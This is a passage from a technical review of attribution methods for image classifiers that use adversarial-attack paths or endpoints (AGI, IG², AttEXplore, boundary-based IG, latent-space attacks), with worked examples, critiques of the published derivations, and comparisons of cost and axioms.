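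Probabilities avoid this because each one depends on all the logits. When the model is nearly certain of the true class $t$, the gradient of a false class's probability is approximately

$$\nabla P_i \approx P_i \left(\nabla S_i - \nabla S_t\right)$$

Climbing that probability widens the gap between the two logits in the false class's favour, which is what a comparison between the classes requires.

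The second claim concerns the penultimate layer, the last layer of features before the class scores (logits). Pan and colleagues note that the logits are usually linear in these features, so the gradient with respect to the features is constant and steepest ascent on them follows a straight line. They conclude that steepest ascent on the input traces the corresponding curve, and that this curve is the shortest path in the space the model has learned. This argument uses logits, but the cancellation argument needs probabilities.

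It also overlooks what happens between the input and the features. Let $\phi(x)$ be the features, $J$ the matrix of their slopes with respect to the input (the Jacobian), and $w$ the weights of the class being climbed. The score is $w \cdot \phi(x)$ and its gradient with respect to the input is $J^\top w$. If the input moves in that direction, the features move along

$$\frac{d\phi}{dt} = J J^\top w$$

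The attack changes pixels, so it can't move the features directly along $w$. The matrix $J J^\top$ stretches some directions more than others, and in a nonlinear network it changes from point to point. For example, with features $(x_1, x_2^2)$ and weights $(1, 1)$, the features move in the direction $(1, 1)$ at $x_2 = 0.5$ but in the direction $(1, 4)$ at $x_2 = 1$, so the path bends in feature space. The path is straight along $w$ only in special cases, such as when $J J^\top$ is a multiple of the identity matrix everywhere.

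AGI also departs from ordinary steepest ascent. Plain gradient steps can stall near a local maximum, so Pan and colleagues used signed steps, which are steepest only under the l-infinity distance. The algorithm divides the gradient by its length before taking the sign, but this has no effect because the sign doesn't depend on length. With signed steps, the features move along $J \, \mathrm{sign}(J^\top w)$, which again need not be parallel to $w$.

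The third claim, which Pan and colleagues state as an assumption, is that the AGI maps for all false classes add up to something equivalent to IG. A similar identity holds exactly along any single path, where the attribution of the true class's probability is minus the sum of the attributions of all the false classes' probabilities. AGI differs because each false class gets its own path and endpoint, and because the program adds up the true class's gradient along every path. Pan and colleagues' formula for the equivalence has a minus sign, which would fit sums of false-class gradients, but by their own definition of AGI the two sides would normally have the same sign.

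The three-class model provides a test with every false class included. With probabilities as scores and very small signed steps, the attributions are as follows, rounded to two decimals:

| Attribution of A's probability | Share of $x_1$ | Share of $x_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI against B | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| AGI against C | −0.08 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Sum of both | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| IG from zero | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.58 |

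IG divides the score almost evenly, while the summed AGI gives $x_2$ more than six times as much as $x_1$. This happens because C shares the evidence in $x_1$ with A, so the attack towards C raises $x_1$. Another baseline would give different IG values, but the derivation does not specify which baseline the sum should match. The totals also differ, because each attack adds its own drop in score. With 20 false classes, the AGI total can approach 20, although no probability exceeds 1.

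One of Pan and colleagues' own pictures also conflicts with an exact match between the IG and AGI maps. IG starting from a black image failed to highlight the shaded body of an elephant, while AGI highlighted it. They count this as an advantage of AGI, which it may be, but equivalent maps would not differ in this way.

None of this makes AGI a bad attribution, because each path still divides a real change in the true class's score, whatever its shape in feature space. The case for a curved path therefore has to rest on experiments, not on the derivation. Pan and colleagues kept the adversarial examples but replaced each curve with a straight line, and the high values became more scattered across the image. This is a fair way to isolate the effect of the path's shape, although the evidence is a set of example pictures. For display, they also raised every value below the 80th percentile to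 that level, which hides differences among the lowest 80% of values.

*Interpretable Machine Learning and Applications* (Pan, 2022), a later dissertation by AGI's first author, lists the choice of baseline and the lack of a unique path as weaknesses that IG and AGI share. AGI generates its baselines and paths automatically, but a different attack would generate different ones. Pan's next method, Negative Flux Aggregation, uses no baseline or path. It adds up gradients over part of a small sphere around the input, so the user chooses the sphere's radius instead.

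### Moving towards another input's features

Zhuo and Ge (2024), in *IG²*, aimed the path at a real example instead of a class. The user picks a reference $x^r$ that the model assigns to another class. The program then moves the original input until its penultimate-layer features resemble those of the reference:

1. Compute the distance between the features of the current input and those of the reference, $\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x^r) \rVert$.
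2. Take the gradient of this distance with respect to the input and divide it by its own length.
3. Move the input against that gradient by a fixed step size.
4. Repeat for a fixed number of steps, and keep every input visited.
5. Integrate the gradient of the predicted class's score along the stored path.

IG² is named for the two gradients it multiplies together, the gradient that moves the input and the gradient of the score being explained. The path ends at the baseline, which is an altered version of the original input and is distinct from the reference.

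IG² is meant to fix two faults in IG. When the baseline is black, IG gives black pixels no credit. Its straight path can also spend much of its length where the score is nearly flat. There the slopes have little to do with the direction of travel, and their small contributions build up as noise. IG² moves the features towards those of another class, so the score should fall quickly at the start. Zhuo and Ge plotted the predicted class's probability along the path for 100 samples from each of three datasets. The probability left the flat region sooner on IG²'s path than on the straight line or the path of Guided IG.

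They illustrate the problem with the straight line using the function $\max(x_1, x_2 - 1)$ at the input $(3, 3)$. On the straight line from $(0, 0)$, $x_1$ is always larger than $x_2 - 1$, so IG gives $x_1$ all the credit. With $(0, 0)$ as the reference, IG² first lowers $x_1$ until the two terms are equal, then lowers both and ends at $(0, 1)$, so $x_2$ gets some credit.

The example also shows how a numerical implementation can overcount. After the first stretch, the path runs along the kink where the two terms are equal. If the program lowers whichever term is larger at each step and credits it with the whole step, $x_1$ receives 3 and $x_2$ receives 2. These sum to 5, although the score fell only from 3 to 0. A program that stays exactly on the kink and splits the slope equally gives the correct values, 2 and 1. Real networks have many kinks, so a path that keeps returning to one can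 overcount even with small steps.

The path is not straight in feature space even though it aims at the reference's features, because the same Jacobian $J$ lies between the pixels and the features. The features therefore move along $-J J^\top(\phi(x) - \phi(x^r))$ rather than directly towards those of the reference. Unlike an attack on the explained score, IG² can raise the score as it steps towards the reference, so input features can receive negative attributions.

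Zhuo and Ge say that IG² uses the same optimisation as PGD but is not an adversarial attack, because it does not require the input to stay near the original. On ImageNet, they took 500 steps of length 1,024, with pixel values from 0 to 255. The whole path is long, but a 299 by 299 pixel colour image has 268,203 values, so a step that moved them all equally would change each by about 2.

The choice of reference affects the result. Zhuo and Ge give an example from TREC, a set of questions sorted by the type of answer they call for. The model correctly classified "What was the name of the Protestant revolt against the supremacy of the Pope?" as asking for an entity. IG gave the most weight to "what" and "against". With references from other classes, IG² usually highlighted "revolt". It also highlighted "name" with some references, but not when the reference was a question about a person or place,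 which often contains that word too. References from the same class reversed the sign of "revolt", and Zhuo and Ge left them out because they found the results confusing.

On ImageNet, references from classes similar to the predicted one gave maps that were less noisy but covered less of the object than those from unrelated classes. Step size had a similar effect, with small steps concentrating the map on a few features and large ones spreading it out. By default, Zhuo and Ge average the maps from randomly chosen references of other classes. They say about ten are usually needed for good results.

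This average is broader than any single map because it shows what separates the input from a mixture of other classes. AGI averages over classes for the same reason. In both methods, the user no longer chooses a black image but still chooses what to compare the input with.

### Following the loss

*MFABA* is simpler because the loss gradient that it adds up also moves the input. It needs neither a target class nor a reference.

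A second-order expansion explains why averaging the gradients at the two ends of each step makes its sums more accurate. If $g$ is the gradient at the start of a step $d$ and $g'$ is the gradient at the end, the change in loss is approximately

$$g \cdot d + \tfrac{1}{2} \, d^\top H d \approx \tfrac{1}{2}(g + g') \cdot d$$

where the matrix $H$ holds the second derivatives. The two sides agree because $Hd$ is roughly the change in gradient over the step, $g' - g$. The program therefore gets second-order accuracy without computing any second derivatives. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration*, describe MFABA as using higher-order derivatives at a higher computational cost. That is hard to reconcile with the formula, which needs only one extra gradient for the whole path.

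In *AttEXplore*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024) argued that AGI's targeted attacks add unnecessary contributions to the map. A path may pass through the regions of several other classes before it reaches its target, and AGI keeps adding up gradients there. In the koala example, a path towards "polecat" might cross into "wombat" first, and part of the map would then describe how the koala's score changes among inputs that the model already classifies as wombats.

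They were also concerned that the decision boundary's exact position may be an accident of training, since training images usually lie far from it. An attack can exploit such an accident without changing anything important to other models' decisions. They therefore borrowed from transferable attacks, which use one model to craft adversarial examples that other models also misclassify.

AttEXplore takes each step as follows:

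1. Make 20 copies of the current image and add random noise to each.
2. Apply the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites an image as a weighted sum of wave patterns from coarse to fine.
3. Multiply the weights by random factors and convert the result back into an image.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss for the original answer at each altered copy, and average the gradients.
5. Move every feature of the current image by a fixed amount in the direction of the average's sign.
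6. Multiply the movement by the same average and add the product to each feature's total.

With $\bar g$ for the average gradient, $\eta$ for the step size and $\odot$ for multiplication feature by feature, the attribution after ten steps is

$$A = \sum_t \eta \, \mathrm{sign}(\bar g_t) \odot \bar g_t = \eta \sum_t |\bar g_t|$$

As in the earlier signed-gradient formula, no feature can receive a negative value. The total is positive even if the loss at the actual input falls during a step.

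The averaging breaks the link to the chain rule because the gradients come from altered copies of the images that are not on the path. The attributions therefore need not sum to the change in loss. If the alteration only added noise, the average would estimate the gradient of a smoothed loss, and the attributions would approximately sum to the change in that smoothed loss. Rescaling the frequencies complicates even this, because the formula uses the gradient with respect to each altered copy rather than the original image. Zhu and colleagues claim that AttEXplore satisfies sensitivity and implementation invariance.

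They justify altering the input by arguing that it is a way to explore the model's parameters. A linear model with weights $(1, 2)$ and input $(3, 4)$ outputs 11, and setting either the first feature or the first weight to zero reduces the output to 8. The argument extends to the first layer of a neural network, where a linear change to the input is equivalent to a change in the weights that receive it. But altering an image doesn't change the weights of later layers in this way, so the copies sample only a limited family of neighbouring models.

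The objection about crossing several boundaries also applies to AttEXplore. Its untargeted path doesn't have to reach a particular class, but it can still cross into one wrong class and then another, because the published formulas contain no rule for stopping when the model's answer changes and the settings fix the number of steps at ten.

The paper also gives a formula for AGI that adds up the false class's gradient, but AGI's algorithm adds up the true class's gradient. With the false class's gradient, each product would be $-\epsilon |\partial f_i / \partial x_j|$, so every feature would receive a negative value or zero.

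### Swapping in other attacks

Zhu and colleagues then generalized AttEXplore into AttEXplore+, a framework in which the user can replace the frequency changes with another attack. They list ten, from plain PGD to attacks that resize, shift or rescale the image before taking gradients. The loss for the original answer still drives the movement, but the choice of attack changes the vector that replaces the loss's gradient in both the step and the sum.

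Several of these attacks use momentum, which carries earlier gradients forward so that the path does not zigzag. With a momentum factor $\mu$, the vector is

$$v_{t+1} = \mu v_t + \frac{\nabla L(x_t)}{\lVert \nabla L(x_t) \rVert_1}$$

where the denominator is the sum of the gradient's absolute values. This may improve an attack, since only the direction matters for moving the input. In an attribution it causes two problems. The credit for the present movement includes slopes from points the path has already left. And dividing by the gradient's size removes information about how fast the loss was changing, so a step with almost no effect can contribute as much as a decisive one.

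The attacks MIG and GRA scored best on most models. MIG (Momentum Integrated Gradients) replaces the gradient in the formula with an IG map computed at each step. Each map needs a baseline, so MIG brings back a choice that AGI was designed to remove. GRA (Gradient Relevance Attack) uses gradients sampled from the neighbourhood of the current input. AttEXplore++, the final version, uses whichever of the two attacks suits the model.

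The paper attributes the improvement to transferability, but the attacks also differ in several other ways, including smoothing, normalisation and the number of gradients per step, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. Transfer attacks also continue after they have fooled the original model, to make the result more robust. These extra steps add the effects of changes made after the decision has flipped to the attribution.

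The average scores varied little across three random seeds, despite the random noise in the copies. But these averages cover many images, and two maps with similar scores can still rank individual pixels differently.

Two other methods adjust the iterative process. According to Zhu and colleagues, Iterative Search Attribution uses scaling parameters so that features gradually gain importance during the search. Local Attribution combines attacks with a search close to the input, to avoid intermediate states that don't help the explanation. AttEXplore raises a similar concern about AGI, that an attack can pass through many inputs before it succeeds and not all of them reveal much about the original decision.

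### Model-dependent paths without an attack

A path can depend on the model without being designed to change its answer. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Guided IG) keeps both of IG's endpoints and changes only the order in which the features move between them. According to Zhuo and Ge, it moves the features with the smallest slopes first. An attack instead prioritizes features with large slopes or moves all features equally.

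The aim is to reduce noise. Features that hardly affect the score reach their final values while their slopes are small, so they receive little credit. Features with large slopes move later and account for most of the change. For example, the product $x_1 x_2$ with the baseline $(1, 0.5)$ and the input $(2, 1)$ has baseline slopes of 0.5 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$. A simplified version that moves one feature at a time moves $x_1$ first, giving it a credit of 0.5, and then $x_2$, giving it 1. IG divides the same total of 1.5 equally, giving each feature 0.75.

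Guided IG is therefore useful when the user has a good reason for choosing a particular baseline, such as a patient's earlier scan. An attack would replace that baseline with an endpoint of its own. But Guided IG has the same problems as the baseline it uses, including giving no credit to pixels that match it. Zhuo and Ge point out that the path must also stay inside the box with the two endpoints as opposite corners, which limits how far it can go to avoid a flat region.

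*FRInGe* (May 2026) moves the input towards maximum uncertainty instead of towards a wrong answer. If uncertainty is measured by entropy, it is highest when all classes have the same probability. Pan and colleagues had described such a point as the ideal destination for AGI, but they thought an attack that only lowers the true class's score would usually fail to reach it, because some false class tends to become dominant. Moving towards uncertainty makes the balance between classes part of the goal. The explanation then concerns why the model has any preference at all, whereas a targeted attack explains why it prefers one class to another.

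### What each route costs

The number of gradient evaluations is a better guide to cost than the number of steps, since some methods need many gradients for each step. At their published settings for ImageNet, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | What moves the input | Gradient that the program adds up | Gradient evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | Fixed straight line | Explained score | Usually 20 to 300 |
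| AGI | A false class's score | True class's score | Up to 800 (20 classes, 20 steps, 2 each) |
| IG² | Distance to a reference's features | Predicted class's score | About 10,000 (10 references, 500 steps, 2 each) |
| MFABA | Loss | Loss, averaged over each step's ends | One more than the number of steps |
| AttEXplore | Loss, averaged over altered copies | The same average | 200 (10 steps, 20 copies) |
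| AttEXplore+ with MIG | IG map of the loss, with momentum | The same vector | Steps times the points in each IG map |
| Guided IG | Smallest slopes first, between fixed ends | Explained score | One per step |

Running time also depends on how many of these evaluations a computer can perform at once. IG's points are all set in advance, so they can be processed together. An attack has to finish one step before it can find the next point. Within each step, AGI can process its 20 classes in parallel, and AttEXplore can do the same with its 20 copies. That leaves 20 sequential steps for AGI, ten for AttEXplore and 500 for IG². Zhuo and Ge report that IG² takes 10 to 20 times as long as IG and about three times as long as Guided IG.

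Published speed comparisons need care for the same reason. Zhu and colleagues measured 47.3 images per second for AttEXplore, 19.7 for IG, 2.3 for Guided IG and 0.9 for AGI. AttEXplore was about 54 times as fast as AGI, but at the settings in the table it needs a quarter as many gradients, which would explain only a fourfold difference. Most of the gap must come from how the programs group the work, or from different settings in that test, rather than from the paths.

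The extra computation improves the map only if the route matters once the endpoint is fixed. Zhuo and Ge tested this on maps of defects in silicon wafers, using the same IG² endpoint with three routes. On one measure, their curved path scored 0.898, better than the straight line's 0.842, while the Guided IG path scored 0.819. Replacing a black baseline with the IG² endpoint also helped the straight line, most clearly in how well the map matched the defects that experts had marked. That score rose from 0.732 to 0.845, and switching to the curved path then added only 0.004.

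## Choosing where the path ends

In Zhuo and Ge's test on silicon wafers, changing the path's endpoint improved the match between the attribution map and the experts' markings far more than changing its route did. The endpoint $x'$ matters so much because of completeness, the property that the attributions sum to $F(x) - F(x')$. Choosing $x'$ therefore determines which difference the method divides among the features.

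Suppose a model detects pneumonia in a chest X-ray. If the path ends at a black image, the attribution explains why the score is higher than for an empty picture. If it ends at the nearest image that the model classifies as healthy, the attribution explains what keeps this X-ray on the pneumonia side of the decision boundary, and the changes may be too small to see. If it ends at a realistic healthy X-ray of the same patient, the attribution explains the score through visible differences between sick and healthy lungs. An attribution map that is correct for one of these comparisons can mislead someone who reads it as another.

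### Boundary attributions

Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, proposed the nearest adversarial example as the endpoint. They reason that a classification depends on which side of a boundary the input falls, so an explanation should describe the boundary nearby. Let $x'$ be the closest input, by l2 distance, that the model assigns to a different class, and let $f_c$ be the logit of the class it originally predicted. Their two methods are

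$$\mathrm{BSM}(x) = \nabla f_c(x'), \qquad \mathrm{BIG}(x) = \mathrm{IG}(x; x')$$

The Boundary-based Saliency Map (BSM) is the gradient at $x'$. Boundary-based Integrated Gradients (BIG) is IG with $x'$ as the baseline. AGI also ends at adversarial examples, but BIG uses only the attack's endpoint, not its route.

In a linear model with two classes, the gradient is perpendicular to the boundary everywhere, so BSM returns the weights. The nearest boundary point lies along the direction of the weights, so $x - x' = t w$ for some positive $t$. BIG therefore gives feature $i$ the value $t w_i^2$, the same value that steepest descent gave.

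A ReLU network is piecewise linear. Each ReLU unit is either on or off, and all the inputs that produce the same pattern of on and off units form a region with flat sides. The gradient is constant inside each region. The decision boundary is also made of flat pieces, and the piece nearest to the input may lie in a different region and face a different way. The gradient at the input is then perpendicular only to the boundary that would exist if the input's own region extended further. As evidence that this happens often, Wang and colleagues note that iterative attacks usually beat the fast gradient sign method.

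In an invented example, a model's score is $F = 2x_1 + x_2 - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)$. The score is 3 at the input $(2, 1)$, and the model's answer changes when it falls to 1. Above $x_1 = 1$ the ReLU cancels any further effect of $x_1$, so the gradient at the input is $(0, 1)$ and a saliency map gives $x_1$ nothing. At the nearest boundary point, $(0.4, 0.2)$, the gradient is $(2, 1)$, so BSM gives $x_1$ twice as much as $x_2$. On the line from the boundary point to the input, the slope for $x_1$ is 2 for the first 37.5% of the way and 0 after that, an average of 0.75. BIG multiplies this average by the change in $x_1$, which is 1.6, and gives $x_1$ a share of 1.2 and $x_2$ the remaining 0.8.

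BIG therefore weights each region's gradient by the length of the line inside that region. Wang and colleagues prefer BIG to BSM because BSM describes only one of the many pieces of the boundary that usually surround an input.

BSM has a flaw that appears only with more than two classes. The boundary between classes $c$ and $j$ is where their logits are equal, so the direction perpendicular to it is $\nabla f_c - \nabla f_j$, but BSM uses only the first term. In the earlier three-class model, the boundary nearest to $(1, 1)$ separates A from B, and its perpendicular is $(2, 1)$. The gradient of A's logit is $(1, 1)$, so BSM gives the features equal scores, although $x_1$ has twice as much effect on the choice between A and B. Explaining the difference between the two logits, instead of A's logit alone, fixes this. The same change moves BIG's shares from 0.8 and 0.4 to 1.6 and 0.4.

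### Searching for the nearest point

Finding $x'$ exactly is NP-hard for piecewise linear networks, as Wang and colleagues note. No known method solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the network. Within a single region the task is easy, because it only requires finding the closest point on a flat surface. The difficulty comes from the number of regions. Twenty ReLU units allow more than a million on-off patterns. Many of these never occur, but a program generally can't determine in advance which regions it can skip.

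An attack uses information about the model only from the regions it passes through. In the example above, steepest descent starts with the gradient $(0, 1)$, lowers only $x_2$ and reaches the boundary at $(2, -1)$. This point is 2 away from the input, only 12% farther than the nearest boundary point, which is 1.79 away. Yet IG from $(2, -1)$ attributes the whole drop of 2 to $x_2$, so $x_1$ loses all of the share it gets when IG starts from the nearest point.

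To reduce this risk, Wang and colleagues ran several attacks and kept the closest adversarial example. They started with PGD at a range of distance limits, then added the Carlini–Wagner attack (CW), which is designed to alter the answer while keeping the change to the input small. Finally, they added AutoPGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size. The table gives the average l2 distance to the endpoint for four ResNet50 networks.

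| Network | PGD alone | PGD and CW | Searches that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard training | 0.412 | 0.120 | 98.7% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 1.288 | 1.096 | 99.9% |
| ImageNet, standard training | 0.549 | 0.548 | 72.1% |
| ImageNet, adversarial training | 2.870 | 2.617 | 74.1% |

AutoPGD improved none of these averages. CW made a large difference on the standard CIFAR-10 network, where PGD's endpoints were on average more than three times as far away. PGD's smallest limit there was 0.2, and it searches for the highest loss within its limit rather than the smallest change that alters the model's answer, so it was unlikely to stop at 0.12. On ImageNet, using more attacks did not raise the success rate. When every attack fails, the program returns PGD's last point, even though the model still gives the original answer there. This happened for 28% of the images with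 the standard ImageNet network.

### Does an adversarial baseline distort the map?

The paper that introduced IG warns against baselines of this kind. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero, but they point out that an adversarial example can also meet this condition. Someone could perturb a picture of a microscope slightly so that its score for "elephant" is zero. An attribution that uses this picture as a baseline may contain artefacts of the perturbation. The paper therefore also recommends that the baseline carry no signal, so that the map shows only properties of the input.

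BIG's endpoint is an altered copy of the input, so the map can't show a microscope from another picture, but it can still show the perturbation. IG multiplies each feature's average slope by $x_i - x'_i$, which for BIG is the perturbation. In a linear model, the map therefore has the same pattern for every input, as it did with steepest descent. By Sundararajan and colleagues' standard, the warning applies to BIG. This matters less if the user wants to know which small changes would alter the answer, because the perturbation is then part of the question.

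BIG also doesn't follow the advice about a near-zero score. At the boundary, the original class is tied with another class, and its probability may still be close to one half. The attributions divide only the drop in score up to that point, so they aren't shares of the whole score.

Wang and colleagues show that a black baseline also affects the attribution. In photographs of dogs, IG credited more of the dog's pixels when the baseline was the opposite colour to the dog, and gave the background more credit when the baseline matched the dog. The model classified one photograph, of a black dog and a white dog, as "Labrador retriever". IG from a black image credited the white dog's body, while BIG put most of the weight on the black dog. When the researchers removed the black dog from the picture, the classification changed to "English foxhound", but when they removed the white dog, it stayed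 the same. This is a sensible test, but it involves only one photograph.

Their larger comparison used 1,500 ImageNet images with boxes drawn around the objects. On the standard network, the share of positive attribution inside the box was 0.54 for BIG and 0.50 for IG. We would expect BIG to score lower than IG if artefacts had dominated its maps. However, averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the input, which doesn't use an endpoint, scored 0.55.

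The nearest adversarial example is precisely defined, unlike "the absence of an object" in an image, but nobody can reliably compute it for a large network. Different attacks may therefore give different endpoints, whereas a black baseline is the same for everyone who uses it.

Akhtar and Jalwana (2023), in *Towards credible visual model interpretation with path attribution*, compared several endpoints on 2,500 ImageNet images, using 150 steps for each method. They inserted pixels in order of attribution, deleted them in the same order, and measured the gap between the two curves of the model's output, where a higher score is better. On a ResNet-50, IG scored 0.300 from random noise, 0.371 from a black image and 0.465 from a plain image of the photograph's average pixel value, while AGI scored 0.400. The average-value image also beat AGI on the other two networks they tried. These results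 show that a better blank image can help more than an attack, but they don't settle the question for adversarial endpoints in general, because the comparison removed AGI's usual thresholding and did not include BIG.

Their endpoint is almost the opposite of an adversarial one, because it must differ from the input by a minimum amount in every pixel while keeping nearly the same logits. Their method scored 0.531 with this endpoint and 0.381 with a black image instead, so nearly all of the improvement came from the endpoint.

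The purpose is to keep the path inside the input's own linear region. In Akhtar and Jalwana's example, $x_1$ has a weight of 4 and $x_2$ a weight of 1 where both features exceed 1, and these weights are swapped where neither does. IG from zero gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ scores of 3 and 4.5 at $(1.5, 1.5)$, but 13 and 7 at $(4, 4)$, so the ranking changes although the same weights apply at both inputs. (Akhtar and Jalwana miscalculate these scores in their paper.) IG correctly describes the path from zero, part of which lies where $x_2$ has the larger weight, though they call such results counter-intuitive. With their alternative, if the logits at both ends of the path match, the shares must sum to about zero by completeness, so the map can rank features by local weight but cannot divide up the score that led to the decision.

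### When the difference itself is the explanation

A simpler idea is to treat the pixels that changed most as the explanation and leave the gradients out of it. In *An Adversarial Approach for Explaining the Predictions of Deep Neural Networks*, Rahnama and Tseng ran PGD with l2 steps and kept the 15% of pixels that changed most in each direction. They divided the image into segments and highlighted those with the highest density of these pixels.

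They checked the threshold by letting the attack change only some of the features. On ImageNet, a ResNet34 kept 88% accuracy when the attack changed only the middle 70% of features, ranked by the change each had received, and 7% when it changed only the outer 30%. The CIFAR-10 results were less regular, with 26% accuracy after an attack on the middle 80% and 50% after one on the middle 90%. The ImageNet result is good evidence that strongly changed pixels matter as a group, but it doesn't show that the size of a pixel's change measures its importance. Features that change equally can account for unequal shares of the drop, as the signed attack on $3x_1 - x_2$ illustrated.

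The amount a pixel changes is an even less reliable guide to its importance when a generator, a neural network trained to produce realistic images, makes the endpoint. In *Visual Explanation by Unifying Adversarial Generation and Feature Importance Attributions*, Charachon, Cournède and colleagues give the example of a classifier that uses bone in CT scans. Bone is bright, so removing it changes those pixels greatly, regardless of how much the bone mattered to the classifier. Generators also make small errors all over the image, which add to the difference between the endpoint and the original.

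They deal with the errors by generating two images, an adversary $x^a$ that receives a different answer and a "stable" copy $x^s$ that keeps the original one. Both have similar reconstruction errors, which largely cancel when the program compares them. To account for importance, they weight the difference by the slopes along a straight line:

$$E_i = (x^a_i - x^s_i)^2 \int_0^1 \left| g_i\big(x^s + \lambda (x^a - x^s)\big) \right| d\lambda$$

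IG would use the plain difference and keep the slope's sign. Squaring the difference loses completeness and brings back some of the bone problem. Suppose one pixel changes by 0.1 with a slope of 10, and another by 0.5 with a slope of 2. Each changes the score by 1, but the formula gives them attributions of 0.1 and 0.5.

Charachon and colleagues tested the maps on chest X-rays showing pneumonia and brain scans showing tumours. They measured the overlap between the highlighted pixels and the experts' annotations as a fraction of the total area the two cover together. The table shows the results for the top 10% of pixels in the X-rays and the top 2% in the brain scans.

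| Map | Pneumonia | Brain tumour |
|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.170 | 0.238 |
| Difference from the original image | 0.221 | 0.322 |
| The same, weighted by slopes | 0.300 | 0.376 |
| Difference from the stable image | 0.299 | 0.411 |
| The same, weighted by slopes | 0.323 | 0.426 |
| The same, weighted and blurred | 0.335 | 0.432 |

The weights helped most where the difference still contained the generator's errors. Once using the stable image had removed those errors, weighting added only 0.024 and 0.015. A version that kept the slopes' signs until after the integration did slightly worse than the unweighted difference from the stable image, at 0.289 and 0.404. Most of the advantage over IG therefore came from a realistic endpoint and a fair comparison image. As Charachon and colleagues acknowledge, overlap with a doctor's annotation doesn't establish which regions the classifier relies on most.

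Weighting works only if the weights measure each pixel's own effect. Sobieski and Biecek (2024), in *Global Counterfactual Directions*, turned a smiling face into an unsmiling one, and the raw difference between the images included the hair clip and eyes as well as the mouth. Since they assumed no access to gradients, they estimated each pixel's slope by dividing the whole change in score between two neighbouring images by that pixel's change. All the pixels move at once, so this attributes the entire change to each of them. Along a straight line, the formula gives every pixel that moves the same attribution, which probably explains why they found the map from a black baseline meaningless. Their path through generated images isn't straight, and its map emphasised the teeth and the tip of the nose. But the contrast between pixels comes from how unevenly each one moved, not from separate measurements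 of the classifier's sensitivity.

### Attacking a latent code

Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, keep the attack but change what it moves. They represent the image by a latent code $z$, a short list of numbers from which a generator $G$ can rebuild it:

1. Find the code whose generated image best matches the original.
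2. Generate the image $G(z)$ and compute the classifier's score for it.
3. Move the code in the direction that raises the score, $z \leftarrow z + \eta \nabla_z f(G(z))$, or the opposite direction to lower it.
4. Repeat until the score reaches a chosen target.

Each step changes the image only in ways the generator can produce, so the endpoint tends to look like a real image. On handwritten digits, the attack lengthened the top-left stroke of a 6 that the model had misclassified as a 0 until the model classified it correctly.

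For photographs of faces, they described the change in words instead of pixels. They trained a simple predictor $g_a$ for each labelled attribute $a$, such as lipstick or glasses, and gave the attribute the score

$$\phi_a = \frac{g_a(x') - g_a(x)}{\text{range of } a}$$

For instance, when the attack made one woman look older to the classifier, the top scores were for whiter hair and less makeup. A doctor or a customer could read a list like this more easily than a heat map.

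But $\phi_a$ is still a raw difference, because the formula doesn't include the classifier's response to the attribute. Suppose the classifier reacts to eye makeup and ignores lipstick, but the generator has learned from its training photographs that the two go together. The attack will remove both, so lipstick will receive a score. To find out whether lipstick matters, we would have to change it alone and watch the classifier's output.

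The list can also leave out the change that mattered. In one example, the attack changed the classifier's judgement of gender and removed the person's hair below the ears, but the dataset had no label for hair length. Goldwasser and Hooker also show faces whose profile, eyes or hair changed when the generator rebuilt them, before the attack began. Comparing the endpoint with the rebuilt image, as Charachon and colleagues do, would keep those errors out of the scores.

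### Checking the endpoint

An attack can cross the boundary and keep going. The gap between the two highest logits at the endpoint shows how far past it the attack went, since the gap is zero on the boundary. A program can remove the overshoot by repeatedly halving the segment between the last input with the original answer and the first with a new one. This finds a point on the boundary, but not necessarily the nearest. The point $(2, -1)$ in the ReLU example is on the boundary and still gives $x_1$ no credit. Only comparing distances across several attacks can reveal this kind of error. Some methods go past the boundary on purpose. Goldwasser and Hooker aimed for a probability of 0.25 or 0.75 in their work on faces, so a user should know the target before comparing totals.

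A failed attack is harder to notice because the map may look normal. The attributions still sum to the difference between the two scores, so the completeness check passes. Plotting software also often rescales the colours, which makes a negligible drop look as vivid as a large one. The user therefore has to check the model's answer at the endpoint. If it hasn't changed, they can raise the distance limit or leave the image out and report how many they excluded. Generated endpoints can also fail to change the answer. Sobieski and Biecek applied a single learned change to chest X-rays, and it altered the classifier's answer for about 91% of images for pleural effusion but only 75% for lung lesions.

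Success rates are a poor measure of whether the endpoints agree. Mądry and colleagues found that PGD from different random starts reaches nearly unrelated endpoints with similar losses. Sobieski and Biecek saw something similar when they learned their change from five different source photographs. All five versions altered the classifier's age prediction for about 96% of faces, but they made different changes to the skin, eyes and chin.

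The remedy for a random start is to run the attack several times, keep the closest endpoint and compare the maps. If two endpoints are about equally close and their maps disagree, the input probably has two boundaries nearby, and each map is correct for its own boundary. Averaging the maps can be misleading, as in the ReLU example, where the two boundary points give shares of $(1.2, 0.8)$ and $(0, 2)$. Their average, $(0.6, 1.4)$, makes $x_1$ look as if it always matters a little, but it matters more than $x_2$ on the path to the first point and not at all on the path to the second.

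## Checking the result against the attribution axioms

Two attacks on the same image can stop at different points on the boundary and give different maps, each correct for its own endpoint. Sundararajan and colleagues considered experiments a poor way to choose between maps, because when a map did badly in a test, they couldn't tell whether the attribution method, the model or the unnatural images the test had created were to blame. So they judged methods by axioms, and several papers on attack paths claim that their own methods satisfy the same axioms.

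The axioms assume that the user supplies the baseline. Here, the baseline is the endpoint that the attack finds. The table covers an attack that always lowers the explained score, uses signed steps and has no random start. A fixed path is the same for every model.

| Axiom | Fixed path, exact integral | Attack path, exact integral | Attack path, finite steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Yes | Yes, relative to the attack's endpoint | Approximately |
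| Sensitivity | Yes, if no feature doubles back | Yes | Yes |
| Zero for unused features | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Implementation invariance | Yes | Yes | Yes, except at kinks |
| Symmetry | Yes for a straight line, not for every path | Yes | Yes, except at kinks |
| Linearity | Yes | No | No |

### Completeness and sensitivity

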